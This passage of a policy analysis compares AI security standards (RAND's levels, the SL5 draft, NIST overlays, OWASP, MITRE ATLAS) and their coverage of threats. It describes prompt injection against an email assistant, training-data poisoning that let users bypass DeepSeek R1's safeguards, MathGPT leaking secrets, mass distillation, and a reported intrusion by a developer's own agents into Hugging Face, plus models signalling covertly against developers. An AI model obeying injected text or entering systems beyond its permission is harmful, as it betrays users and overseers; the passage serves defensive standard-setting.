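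The Forum's members are large AI companies, and they benefit from a division that leaves much of the work to deployers and users. The Forum does accept that developers must still improve their defences against injection. The principle that guidance should match what each party controls is sensible regardless of who proposes it, but standards bodies that followed it strictly would write more than two standards, because toolmakers and users would also need separate guidance. A developer that runs its own agents would have to follow at least two sets.

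The Forum doesn't want each group to start from scratch, either. It considers existing frameworks such as NIST SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 still relevant to the infrastructure that agents run on. Meserole likewise told Congress that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices, and that many of the important controls are common to all cybersecurity.

### Who is responsible for the gaps

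The main objection to separate standards is that no one is responsible for problems that none of them covers. In a response to NIST, Future of Life Institute (2026) warned that a framework that certifies components one by one can approve a system that causes harm as a whole. It was writing about groups of agents that each follow the rules but interact badly, but the same could happen with the developer and the email customer.

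*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly finds that accountability is spread across developers, operators, users and regulators. It calls for governance that covers all of them, including clear legal liability for harm that agents cause.

Tampering with models is one such gap. An attacker may want to change how a model behaves without copying its weights. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a think tank's policy summary, describes how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. IAPS says work like RAND's has drawn some attention to the secrecy of models, but their integrity, meaning freedom from unauthorized changes, gets too little.

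Supporters of separate standards can reply that RAND's report lists integrity among the topics it leaves out, along with others such as availability, misuse of legitimate APIs and what to do after a theft. A reader who checks the scope knows to look elsewhere for those topics.

A broad standard can make a gap in coverage harder to see. If a merged standard kept SL3's line on detecting hostile inputs and added little else, its writers could say it covered prompt injection, and a customer choosing an email assistant would have no reason to look further.

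This reply is persuasive about making gaps visible, but making a gap visible doesn't get anyone to close it. RAND stated in 2024 that integrity was outside its scope, and IAPS later found it still neglected. Many buyers will also see a grade in an advertisement and never read what it covers. Separate standards would work better if each had to list next to the grade the main risks it leaves out and who is responsible for them. The email customer would then have known that the developer's grade did not cover the assistant, and that the customer was responsible for limiting what the assistant could send.

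## The case for a shared base with separate parts

A developer guarding weights and a customer running an email assistant both have to decide who gets which permissions, keep logs and check their suppliers. The third option is to write those common safeguards once, in a shared base with one vocabulary, and add separate parts for weights, applications and agents. The customer would follow the base and the part on agents. A developer that also runs agents would follow several parts but would have to meet the common safeguards only once.

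Nobody has built all of this, but more of it exists than of a merged standard. RAND adapted its SL3 controls from NIST SP 800-53, and several other groups, including MITRE, have started from the same catalog. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*, a guide to securing AI-enabled systems, notes that US federal agencies generally follow a process that already calls for these controls. CIS's AI guides all extend its own existing catalog, the CIS Controls, so that companies don't have to adopt a new framework, according to an April 2026 press release, Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*.

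### How an overlay works

The usual way to add a part to a base is an overlay, a document that adapts an existing set of controls to one use. According to NIST, an overlay can include selected controls from the SP 800-53 catalog, modify them and add guidance. It can also specify many details that NIST deliberately left for each organization to decide.

The control PE-3(8), from the catalog's section on physical security, is a simple example. It calls for access control vestibules, which are small spaces between two sets of interlocking doors that stop an intruder from following an employee inside. NIST left the locations blank. The SL5 Standard, a draft for the highest level of weight security, turns this into a requirement for AI developers as follows:

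1. The writers select the control, because a spy who walks in behind an employee is a realistic threat at SL5.
2. They keep NIST's wording and fill in the blank with "All Red Zone entry and exit points". Red Zones are the hardened areas that contain every system able to reach the protected models and secrets.
3. They add guidance that NIST's text lacks. The vestibules must have multifactor authentication and sensors that detect tailgating.
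4. The developer builds the vestibules, and anyone who later inspects the site knows which doors to look at.

An overlay often builds on a baseline, a set of controls that NIST or another body has already selected for systems of a certain sensitivity. The overlay's writers can then leave out whatever the baseline covers.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The task force's participants include security staff from AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and government specialists. The group's paper *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that on the current path, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The group therefore wants developers, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach SL5 within months of deciding to.

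*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) is a preliminary draft written as an overlay on SP 800-53. It gives three reasons for this format. The SP 800-53 catalog is well tested and is the usual choice for high-security organizations. Organizations that already use it can adopt an overlay more easily. An overlay shows readers what is new at SL5 without restating everything else.

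All of these reasons concern weight security, not customers' agents, so the task force's choice of form is weak evidence that weights and agents belong on one base. The choice does mean that an agent standard could use the same base without anyone rewriting the weight standard first.

Version 0.1 of the draft covers only part of what SL5 would require, so a developer could follow all of it and still be far from SL5. It starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and security features that chip makers must design into their products. It tailors about 40 controls, whereas RAND's version of SL3, two levels lower, has 262.

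Most of the rest should come from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. IL6 is a stack of documents based on SP 800-53. According to the website *SL5 Control Catalog*, it consists of FedRAMP High, a set of rules for national security systems called CNSSI 1253, an overlay for classified information, and FedRAMP+. Where these conflict, the later ones take precedence. The catalog describes SL5 as a baseline that starts from IL6, with further overlays that a developer can select. Thiergart and colleagues promise a detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5 in future revisions, but until they publish it, a developer has to work out much of SL5 for itself.

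SP 800-53 also doesn't contain everything that SL5 needs. The draft takes its rules for secure buildings from standards for US intelligence facilities, because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent. A separate framework covers staff vetting and sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Other controls apply only if they are read broadly. For instance, the draft counts jailbreak attempts and poisoned training data as malicious code so that an existing control covers them. Any shared base will need some additions and broad readings like these. If a part on agents needed many more of both, the base would save less work than its supporters hope.

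### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is writing its own series of overlays on the same catalog, which does include agents. The series began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order required federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Its five proposed use cases are generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers.

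In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) proposed to spread these over an introduction and four volumes:

| Volume | Subject | Material released by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8605 | Overview and method | Outline |
| 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants | Outline with sample controls |
| 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Description of the use case |
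| 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Description of the use case |
| 8605D | Using agents, alone or in groups | Descriptions of the two use cases |

The project seems to be running late. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the first two drafts to the third quarter, which ended in June, and promised final versions of all the volumes in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline when NIST updated it in October.

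Little can be said yet about what the agent parts will add, because NIST has not published controls for single-agent or multi-agent systems, and the agent volume is last in the planned order. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single-agent system as one that makes decisions and acts towards complex goals with limited human supervision. The multi-agent description is nearly identical, except that several agents coordinate their actions. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, gives the example of an office assistant that creates calendar entries, which is close to the email assistant.

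The one hint in the predictive AI outline is that it tailors AC-6, the control on least privilege, which means giving each user only the access that a job requires. NIST's proposed guidance applies the rule to AI agents as well as people, and suggests giving each automated service its own identity instead of a shared account. AC-6 is already in NIST's moderate baseline, so a customer that had adopted this baseline before setting up its email assistant should already have limited the assistant's permissions. But the customer might not have realized that the rule applied to software that writes emails, which a sentence or two in an overlay could have made clear.

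I expect this to be common, since so many of the items on OWASP's lists are failures to apply an old rule to a new kind of system.

### One control in two overlays

SC-7(10) appears in both the SL5 draft and NIST's outline, so it is a small test of how much a shared base can cover. In NIST's catalog, this control calls for organizations to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at a frequency they choose.

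For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the isolated systems that hold the weights. The limit works because weights are usually much larger than any other data that has to leave. NIST's outline for predictive AI focuses more on what an attacker can learn by using a model. It suggests testing whether someone can feed data into the model to extract more of its training data. A limit that made stealing terabytes of weights impractical would do almost nothing to stop a model from revealing one applicant's medical history.

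The two overlays therefore share a goal and a control number but require almost entirely different work. A supplier that claims to meet SC-7(10) tells a buyer very little unless it also names the overlay. But someone who knows the control can quickly find both versions and compare them, which is much harder with two standards that have nothing in common.

Neither overlay specifies how often to test, so one developer could follow the SL5 draft and test weekly while another follows it and tests yearly. RAND worried about this flexibility, and a shared base removes it only where each part sets specific values. NIST's overlays are also voluntary, and organizations can adapt them further, so they would need firmer requirements before anyone could grade a company against them.

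### How to combine the grades

If each part has its own grade, someone has to decide whether and how to combine the grades. Two older standards that RAND cited as examples of concrete requirements do this differently.

FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. A module receives a level from 1 to 4 in each of several areas, such as physical security and authentication, and its overall level is the lowest of these. The SL5 draft requires at least Level 3 on this scale for the devices that encrypt traffic between a developer's sites.

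IEC 62443, a standard for industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs. It gives each zone a profile of seven separate security levels, one for each group of requirements. These groups include control of who can use the system, confidentiality of data and availability. The controls of a chemical reactor might need a high level for availability, because an interruption could be dangerous, and a much lower one for confidentiality.

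Suppose an AI company scores 4 for weight storage, 3 for insider controls, 2 for agent permissions and 1 for input handling. These scores are invented, and no current standard awards all four. The company can then afford one improvement:

| Rule | Score now | Weight storage rises to 5 | Input handling rises to 2 | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 | 2 | Work on the weakest area |
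| Average | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 | The cheapest improvement in any area |
| Profile | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 2 | Work on whichever area buyers or regulators ask about |

The average is the worst of the three. It counts a move from level 1 to level 2 as much as a move from level 4 to level 5, even though the budget of RAND's attackers grows tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. It also lets a company offset a serious weakness with strength elsewhere. A company that scored 4, 4, 1 and 1 would have the same average as the one in the example.

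Using the lowest score as the overall grade makes sense when all the areas protect the same thing, because a thief will take the easiest route to it. RAND's levels for weights work this way. The method makes less sense when the areas protect different things, since a government worried about weight theft would see a grade of 1 and could not tell that the cause was a chatbot with no access to the weights. If prompt injection remains unsolved, most companies that run agents might also be stuck near the bottom, and protecting their weights better would not raise their grades.

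A reasonable compromise would be to use the lowest score within each part and report the parts separately. Weight storage and insider controls both protect the weights, so the company would get 3 for weights and 1 for its agents. If one of those agents could reach the weights, its scores would also count towards the weights grade, which would fall to 1 until the company cut off the agent's access. This would deal with attacks like the one on Cline, which start in an application and end in the infrastructure.

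The compromise is probably too strict on agents. An agent with weak input handling but very narrow permissions may be fairly safe. The agent part would have to specify how far one defence can make up for another, and there isn't yet much evidence to base that on.

### Whether buyers would accept a profile

Buyers and lawmakers may still want one number. A procurement officer can compare a supplier at SL3 with one at SL4 in seconds, but comparing two profiles requires some idea of which parts matter. Suppliers with separate scores would also advertise their best one, which a merged grade was supposed to prevent.

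This objection isn't very serious for lawmakers and large buyers. "At least 4 for weights and 2 for agents" fits in one line of a contract, and a buyer can leave out the parts that don't apply. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of a NIST draft, notes that US procurement rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, which is far more complicated than a profile with three or four numbers.

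A profile of separate grades works less well for small customers, who are unlikely to read it. The standard could require suppliers to show the grade for the part that covers the product on sale, so that an advertisement for an email assistant had to give the agent grade first. If someone is going to reduce the profile to one number anyway, the standard's writers should choose the rule for doing so. Using the lowest score would mislead fewer people than using the average. A cautious buyer might then reject some suppliers unnecessarily, but would be less likely to trust an insecure assistant.

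### Whether the parts would stay together

The other worry is that the parts would diverge until they shared little more than a numbering system. In one early sign of this, Thiergart and colleagues cite the December 2020 text of SP 800-53, while NIST's outline links to the newer release 5.2.0. The difference is small and easy to fix in a draft.

The difference in baselines matters more. NIST assumes that an organization has already adopted its moderate baseline, although it plans to revisit this assumption after feedback. The SL5 Standard will build on IL6, which is much stricter. The two projects therefore share a catalog but not a minimum set of controls for every organization. Choosing that minimum would be difficult because IL6 would be far too strict for a shop with a chatbot, and even the moderate baseline may be too strict.

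Outside its overlay series, NIST has also drafted SP 800-239, which analyses threats to AI data centres and recommends ways to secure access, computation and storage. The draft was open for comment until September 25, 2026. Mondaq reports that the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by data centre operators, their tenants and model owners, but puts more emphasis on the operators. Much of the draft overlaps with the SL5 Standard. If the final version uses different terms or requirements from that standard, developers will have to reconcile the two, even though both draw on NIST's work.

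Supporters of a shared base can reply that separate standards drift too, and that common control numbers at least make the differences easier to find. NIST also plans to refine its earlier draft volumes as it learns from the later ones. That should keep the NIST series consistent, but the SL5 Task Force and RAND don't have to follow NIST's changes. Someone would have to track which parts depend on each control and get their owners to update them whenever the base changes. This work is tedious and needs steady funding for years, and so far nobody has taken it on.

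## Which attacks each standard leaves out

Supporters of a merger say that no existing standard covers some attacks, while supporters of separate standards say that each handles its own subject well. Readers can check both claims against the text of the standards, where the boundaries are less clear than the stated scopes suggest.

### RAND's exclusions

RAND left out integrity, availability and misuse of legitimate APIs. It also left out poisoned training data and prompt injection that does not lead to code execution, reasoning that a thief is less likely to use these to get at the weights. That seems right for most prompt injection, including the attack on the email assistant.

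Attacks on a model's integrity are harder to leave out of a standard for securing weights. RAND notes that if a developer relies on a model for security, for example to spot prompt injection or malicious network traffic, an attacker might manipulate that model as a step towards theft. Attacks on a model's behaviour will threaten the weights more often as developers hand more of their defence to AI.

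SL3 includes a measure that protects integrity. The developer keeps a read-only "gold image" of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently compares the running copies with it. RAND says developers could extend this to the rest of the system, so one new clause would give them the start of an integrity standard. That clause would not protect against poisoned training data, though, because the software around a poisoned model would still match its gold image.

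RAND's recommendations also cover API misuse, although RAND excluded it from the attacks it analysed. At SL3, developers must monitor and block queries that try to jailbreak the model, ask about dangerous content, attempt an injection or look like distillation.

One of the 38 routes is "organizationally approved access", by which RAND means that some or all of the organization's leaders knowingly cooperate with the attacker, perhaps for money. The term does not refer to an employee who abuses a valid login. The routes for bribery, extortion and planted job candidates cover dishonest employees.

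SL3 addresses insider threats partly by limiting how many people have access to the weights. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with a cap on output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless far fewer people had access, while others thought such cuts were unnecessary or unworkable.

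### What RAND includes about attacks on models

An application security team would recognize three of the routes. One is prompt-triggered code execution, in which an attacker writes a prompt that makes a model run harmful code. RAND's example is MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code. An attacker got it to write code that exposed the application's environment variables, the settings where programs often keep passwords and keys.

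Researchers have used model extraction to recover one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through ordinary API access. Experts' views on extracting a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Distillation doesn't require recovering the weights, because the attacker trains another model to imitate the original.

RAND groups its defences against such attacks under "AI Model Resilience":

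| Level | Measures added |
|---|---|
| SL2 | A secret prefix before every user's prompt; training on examples of known attacks |
| SL3 | A separate component that blocks hostile inputs; a limit on queries per credential |
| SL4 | A separate component that blocks suspicious outputs; small random changes to outputs |
| SL5 | The same response time for every query |

RAND considers the measures at SL2 to SL4 less reliable than most of its others and expects them to change quickly. This is a problem for supporters of a merger, who would be extending the levels from their weakest section. The measures also cover the model's inputs and outputs. A filter at SL3 might catch the email customer's hostile message, but if the filter missed it, nothing in the table would stop the assistant from sending private mail to a stranger.

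### What the SL5 Standard covers

Thiergart and colleagues set a wider goal for the SL5 Standard than RAND did for its levels. They want to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Their list of critical assets includes a model's inputs, which an attacker could use to poison it, and its outputs, which an attacker could use to distil it. They also name adversarial inputs as a threat, and the draft has a procedure for them:

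1. All outside data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems.
2. Automated tools screen it for poisoning, jailbreaks and other hostile content. This applies to anything a model might read, including code, images and configuration files.
3. Suspicious data goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample.
4. Only data that passes may move inside.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They ask developers to record which detector version screened which data, so they can rescan it when detectors improve.

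This procedure protects models that a developer uses internally. It does not cover models served to customers, because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible components and no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues therefore mark as not applicable the part of SC-7, NIST's control on network boundaries, that tells organizations to put publicly accessible components on separate subnetworks. They write mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which would get more value from running its best model internally than from selling access to it.

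RAND had left this question open. Its SL5 keeps weights on an isolated network "except for production use", and RAND called for more research on how to serve customers at that level. Under the SL5 Standard, a developer could truthfully claim SL5 for its internal model while selling customers, including the email customer, access to a different model on ordinary servers.

Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models that turn against their developers as a form of insider threat. They include no measures aimed specifically at such models in version 0.1, but expect defences against states to help. For example, experiments that a model writes and runs have to stay in confined environments, away from the systems that hold the weights. Shielded racks would also block the covert signals that, according to the draft, an advanced model might send by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware.

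### What OWASP and ATLAS leave out

None of the 20 entries on OWASP's two lists is mainly about physical access, staff vetting or tampered chips. Both lists have a supply chain entry, but most of their readers assemble applications from other companies' models, data and software, and rarely choose the hardware.

MITRE ATLAS covers somewhat more. It includes the abuse of valid accounts, and it counts compromised hardware as a form of attack on the AI supply chain. But its physical access technique covers access to the surroundings that a model's cameras or other sensors observe, not access to the server room.

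The physical attacks in RAND's list range from a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device to military takeover. RAND's example of a takeover is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centres across the country on the first day. It is reasonable for OWASP to leave out military takeover, because an application developer can do very little about it.

OWASP and ATLAS also do not sort attackers by strength. OWASP's advice on prompt injection is the same whether a company expects an attack from a student or an intelligence agency. This matters less for applications than for weights, since a student can write an effective injection, but a ministry that runs agents on sensitive files would want to know how much more it should do.

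ATLAS omits some attacks partly because MITRE's older catalog, ATT&CK, already covers attacks on ordinary IT systems. MITRE describes AI as adding new kinds of attack to these systems. A security team that uses both catalogs misses much less than one that uses only ATLAS.

Deployers should worry about the personnel gap in particular, because a bribed employee who can edit the email assistant's instructions can change what it does without prompt injection. SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and a deployer could apply the same rule almost word for word to an agent's instructions and permissions. Supporters of a shared base have this kind of safeguard in mind.

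### The coverage table

The table shows how each of the four documents treats nine threats. "Covered" means the document deals with the threat directly. "Partly" means it deals with only some forms of the threat, or names the threat without specific measures. Each cell cites the clause or entry on which the mark is based. For the SL5 Standard, "absent" means absent from version 0.1.

| Threat | RAND's levels | SL5 Standard | OWASP lists | ATLAS |
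|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection that hijacks a customer's agent | Partly: not among the 38 routes, but SL3 monitoring blocks injection attempts | Absent: SC-7 allows no public components | Covered: prompt injection; agent goal hijack | Covered: LLM prompt injection |
| Distillation through ordinary accounts | Covered: model distillation; SL3 monitoring | Partly: section 1.1 lists outputs as assets, but no control deals with a public API | Partly: unbounded consumption | Covered: model extraction through an API |
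| Use of a restricted model through a supplier's access | Partly: SL3 supplier security; the limits on people apply to weights, not queries | Covered: SC-7 bars outside connections; PE-2(3) requires escorts for vendors | Absent: the entry on identity abuse is about agents | Covered: valid accounts |
| Poisoned training data | Absent: excluded in chapter 5 | Covered: AC-4(15) | Covered: data and model poisoning | Covered: poisoned training data |
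| Disruption of the service | Absent: excluded in chapter 2 | Partly: section 1.1 names availability; SR-3(1) diversifies suppliers | Partly: unbounded consumption | Covered: denial of AI service |
| Bribed or malicious staff | Covered: SL3 insider threat program | Covered: PM-12 and PS-3 | Absent: no entry | Partly: valid accounts |
| Break-in at a data centre | Covered: seven physical routes | Covered: section 2 and PE-3(8) | Absent: no entry | Absent: the physical technique is about sensors |
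| Tampered chips | Covered: machine-learning supply chain compromise; SL4 hardware audits | Covered: SR-9 and SR-10 | Partly: supply chain entries | Partly: one form of AI supply chain compromise |
| A model that acts against its developer | Absent: none of the 38 routes | Partly: section 1.1 names it; CM-7(5) confines experiments | Covered: rogue agents | Absent: the techniques are those of outside attackers |

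At least one of the four documents covers each threat, so a company that followed all four would miss few threats entirely. That weakens the claim that the standards leave some attacks uncovered. But hardly any company has a reason to follow all four. The email customer would probably read only OWASP's lists, so it would find nothing about its own staff.

"Covered" also means different things in different columns, and a mapping between standards could easily hide the difference. OWASP describes poisoned data and suggests remedies, while the SL5 Standard requires developers to keep unscreened data out of their systems. An inspector could partly check a developer's claim to meet the SL5 requirement.

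The mark for RAND on hijacked agents is generous because the developer does the SL3 monitoring. The developer sees the text that reaches the model but may not know what the customer lets its assistant do. For example, "forward the latest invoices to this address" might be an attack on one customer and a normal request from another.

### Four incidents

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, fits the first row because an attacker could exploit it without running code or accessing the weights. OWASP and ATLAS cover this kind of attack directly. Adding a single clause to RAND's levels would not cover it, because useful requirements would have to cover what an assistant may read, whom it may write to and when a person must approve. Those rules would be enough to make up a standard for agents, which would not need the rules on storing weights. EchoLeak therefore supports improving the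 requirements for agents rather than merging the standards.

The distillation that Anthropic reported in February 2026 is a better test of the security levels for model weights, because RAND had listed distillation as an attack route two years earlier. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer might easily exceed.

SL3's limit on queries per credential would probably not have stopped the distillation through 24,000 accounts. RAND suggests that even at 100 tokens per second, a thief would need months to extract all the weights through one set of credentials. At that rate, 24,000 accounts could together extract 2.4 million tokens per second. Distillation also requires much less output than recovering every weight.

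SL3's rule that developers look for unusual patterns across all users at once is more useful. RAND included it to catch attacks that use many fake accounts, so the levels as written already covered the Anthropic case. They would not cover someone buying conversation logs from real customers, because those customers would be using the model normally. A clause against reselling outputs could forbid this, but developers would find it hard to enforce.

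In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, through a contractor. If they could use the model but not copy its weights, SL3's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people would not apply, because RAND distinguishes access to the weights from using them to answer queries.

Another SL3 measure that might apply requires any supplier whose staff or services could reach the developer's sensitive materials to be about as secure as the developer. The measure is not limited to weights, but it is unclear whether the ability to query a restricted model counts as sensitive material. Adding one sentence to the standard could clarify this. The developer and its suppliers could comply without any help from customers, so this gap is a weak reason to merge the standards.

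The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the hardest of the four to classify, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents and the main victim was another company. RAND's attacker classes describe people with budgets, not a developer's own models, though many of RAND's measures would work against both. In one SL4 test that closely resembles the incident, the developer checks that the isolation holds by placing software beside the weights and having it try to copy itself and contact the internet.

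With such measures, a developer could keep its weights safe while its agents broke into other companies from a less protected network. The SL5 Standard would protect outsiders more, largely as a side effect, because agents on a network with no outside connections could not have reached Hugging Face. But that solution doesn't work for customers whose agents need the internet.

A new clause could require developers to keep the agents they test out of systems those agents have no permission to enter. It would fit in a weight standard as well as anywhere else, because the same company runs the tests and protects the weights. Agents that customers run would need similar rules, and OWASP's entry on rogue agents is a better starting point for those than anything in the weight levels.

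### When a new clause is enough

A new clause is probably enough to cover an omitted attack if the organization that already follows the standard could implement the clause and the attack threatens something the standard already protects. Resale of outputs and access through suppliers meet both conditions. Poisoned training data meets only the first, so RAND would have to widen its standard's purpose to include integrity, as Thiergart and colleagues did. A hijacked email assistant meets neither, because the customer chooses the assistant's permissions and the attacker wants the customer's mail.

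RAND's rule for choosing attack routes could settle some of these cases. RAND accepted a route if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. Without public evidence, it accepted a route if several experts testified to real cases, or if most of those who commented thought the attack was new but likely. Every route also had to help a thief get closer to the weights. If investigators documented a theft that began with a hijacked agent, the weight levels would cover that kind of agent under this rule, even if the standards stayed separate.

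Merging the standards would make more sense if attacks on AI applications often led to stolen weights. The attack on Cline shows that an injection can lead to stolen credentials, and the Hugging Face intrusion shows that agents can reach a developer's own secrets. Neither is known to have ended in the theft of weights, and people remember such incidents because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of how often weights are stolen this way. Public records may never provide much better evidence, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

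Developers could produce better evidence. At SL3, they already have to give an elite outside team an employee's credentials and let it try to reach the weights. They could run the same exercise from a hijacked agent, with whatever permissions the agent normally has, and report how far the team got. If teams at several companies often reached the weights, it would be hard to defend separate standards for agents that run inside a developer's network. If they almost never did, a clause that keeps agents away from the weights would probably be enough. Neither result would be much evidence about a shop's chatbot, which has no route to the weights except the developer's public API.

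## Whether mapping tables can join separate standards

A company that follows two standards usually compares them with a crosswalk, a table that maps the requirements of one to those of the other. A crosswalk can match two related requirements even though meeting one does very little towards meeting the other. If crosswalks worked perfectly, there would be little reason to merge weight security levels with threat catalogs. Developers could keep RAND's levels, deployers could keep OWASP's lists, and anyone who needed both could look up the matching rows.

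Suppose the supplier of the email assistant gives its customer a table in which the row for prompt injection lists control AC-4(15) from NIST SP 800-53 and marks it "met". That entry could be true while the assistant remains completely vulnerable to the hostile email.

### How experts make a crosswalk

NIST's method for making these tables comes from Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. It adds three steps to whatever process the experts already use:

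1. Write down who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of items it compares, in which direction, and how complete it will be.
2. Choose a style, meaning a fixed way to describe each link.
3. Compare the items in pairs, and record each relationship and the reason for it. It is best to start with a sample and have other experts review it.

Many existing tables show only that two items are related. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a standard whose control on identity governance maps to AC-2, NIST's control on account management. A reader can't tell whether the two controls are equivalent, one helps to achieve the other, or they merely overlap. Such a table saves people a little time by pointing them to the right page, but they still have to read both documents.

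A more informative style of mapping uses five relationships from set theory. The last column below is an inference from the definitions, and it holds only if the experts compared what the requirements achieve.

| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | What a company that meets A can claim about B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The same content, though perhaps in different words | It meets B |
| Superset | A contains everything in B and more | It meets B |
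| Subset | B contains everything in A and more | It meets part of B |
| Intersects | They overlap, but each has content that the other lacks | It meets some part of B, but the table doesn't show which |
| No relationship | They do not overlap | Nothing |

Experts can compare two requirements by their wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out, and the choice can change how closely the requirements appear to match. One item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework covers credentials for "users", while its counterpart in NIST's Privacy Framework covers credentials for "individuals". The two items intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people in both documents. The results matter most for security, but they are the hardest to judge from the text alone.

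A mapping also depends on who judges the match. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* defines the relationship as one that the developer of the mapped document asserts. A developer may therefore decide how closely its own framework matches NIST's work, and most developers would like theirs to look compatible. Review by outside experts should reduce this bias, but probably not remove it.

### Why chains of mappings fail

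NIST runs a program that encourages experts to write mappings in a standard form and displays them in one place for comparison. Comparing every pair of ten standards directly would take 45 tables, while mapping each standard to SP 800-53 would take only ten. However, anyone comparing two of the ten would then have to go through SP 800-53, which works only for some relationships.

If A is equal to B and B is equal to C, then A is equal to C. Subsets work the same way. But if A intersects B and B intersects C, nothing follows about A and C. Suppose standard A requires staff vetting, cameras and backups, while standard B requires staff vetting and logging. Every version of standard C in this table intersects B:

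| What C requires | Relationship of A to C |
|---|---|
| Vetting, cameras, backups | Equal |
| Vetting, cameras, backups, encryption | Subset |
| Vetting, cameras | Superset |
| Cameras, logging | Intersects |
| Logging, encryption | No relationship |

All five outcomes are possible, so a company can't tell from the two links whether its work on A counts towards C. Someone still has to compare A and C directly, which the hub was meant to make unnecessary.

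Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set theory style mainly when few links are marked "intersects", as between two versions of one standard. They also describe a style that records how one item helps achieve another, and warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. A table joining RAND's levels to OWASP's lists would be a poor candidate for chaining, because the two have different purposes and so would probably have many partial overlaps.

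### How a table can lose prompt injection

A developer might use OWASP's list as an intermediate step to show how its defences against RAND's attack routes relate to SP 800-53. For one route, prompt-triggered code execution, the chain of mappings would look like this.

RAND's examples of this route include the attack on MathGPT and a flaw that NVIDIA's red team found in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. OWASP's entry on prompt injection also covers attacks that run no code, such as the one on the email assistant. So a company that has dealt with RAND's route has dealt with only part of OWASP's entry.

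**From OWASP to SP 800-53.** OWASP's entry is a threat and AC-4(15) is a control, so an expert first has to put them in comparable terms. The expert can do this by comparing the text an attacker might send with the material the control requires a company to look for. Under AC-4(15), a company examines information that moves between security domains, such as from an outside network to an internal one, and blocks any "unsanctioned information". NIST leaves each company to define that term, but its examples are malicious code, information that should not leave the source network, and executable code that could harm systems at the destination. The threat and the control therefore intersect, because an injection that contains malicious code would count as unsanctioned, but one written in plain English probably wouldn't.

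**From SP 800-53 to the SL5 Standard.** Thiergart and colleagues fill in NIST's blank with "adversarial content", which they define as poisoning attempts, jailbreak attempts and adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause model errors). The definition doesn't name prompt injection, but it applies to prompts, and "adversarial content" is hard to read as excluding injection.

The definition matters more than the control number. Three companies could all truthfully record AC-4(15) as met:

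| What the company defines as unsanctioned information | What probably happens to the email customer |
|---|---|
| Malicious code | The hostile email gets in, because it contains no code, and the private mail gets out |
| Confidential mail leaving the company | The hostile email gets in, but the filter may stop the assistant's reply |
| Adversarial content, as in the SL5 Standard | The filter may stop the hostile email, if it recognizes the attack |

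A table that shows only the control number and the word "met" would look the same for all three companies. A buyer who wanted protection from injection could easily pick the company that scans only for malicious code.

A developer who follows the chain can also misunderstand the route it started with. RAND's route has "code" in its name and NIST's examples mention code twice, so someone who compared wording would probably link them. But in the MathGPT attack, the model generated the code itself. An attacker can describe in ordinary language what the code should do, so a scanner at the network boundary would find no code to block.

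This example matters more to developers and government suppliers than to ordinary deployers. According to NIST, controls like AC-4(15) mostly concern specialized systems that connect networks of different sensitivity, and off-the-shelf products generally lack the more advanced of these controls. A shop with a chatbot probably wouldn't claim AC-4(15). But SP 800-53 has many controls with blanks for companies to fill in, and the same loss can happen with any of them.

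The table should show each control with the value the company chose for it, such as "AC-4(15), with adversarial content as unsanctioned information".

### What published mappings leave out

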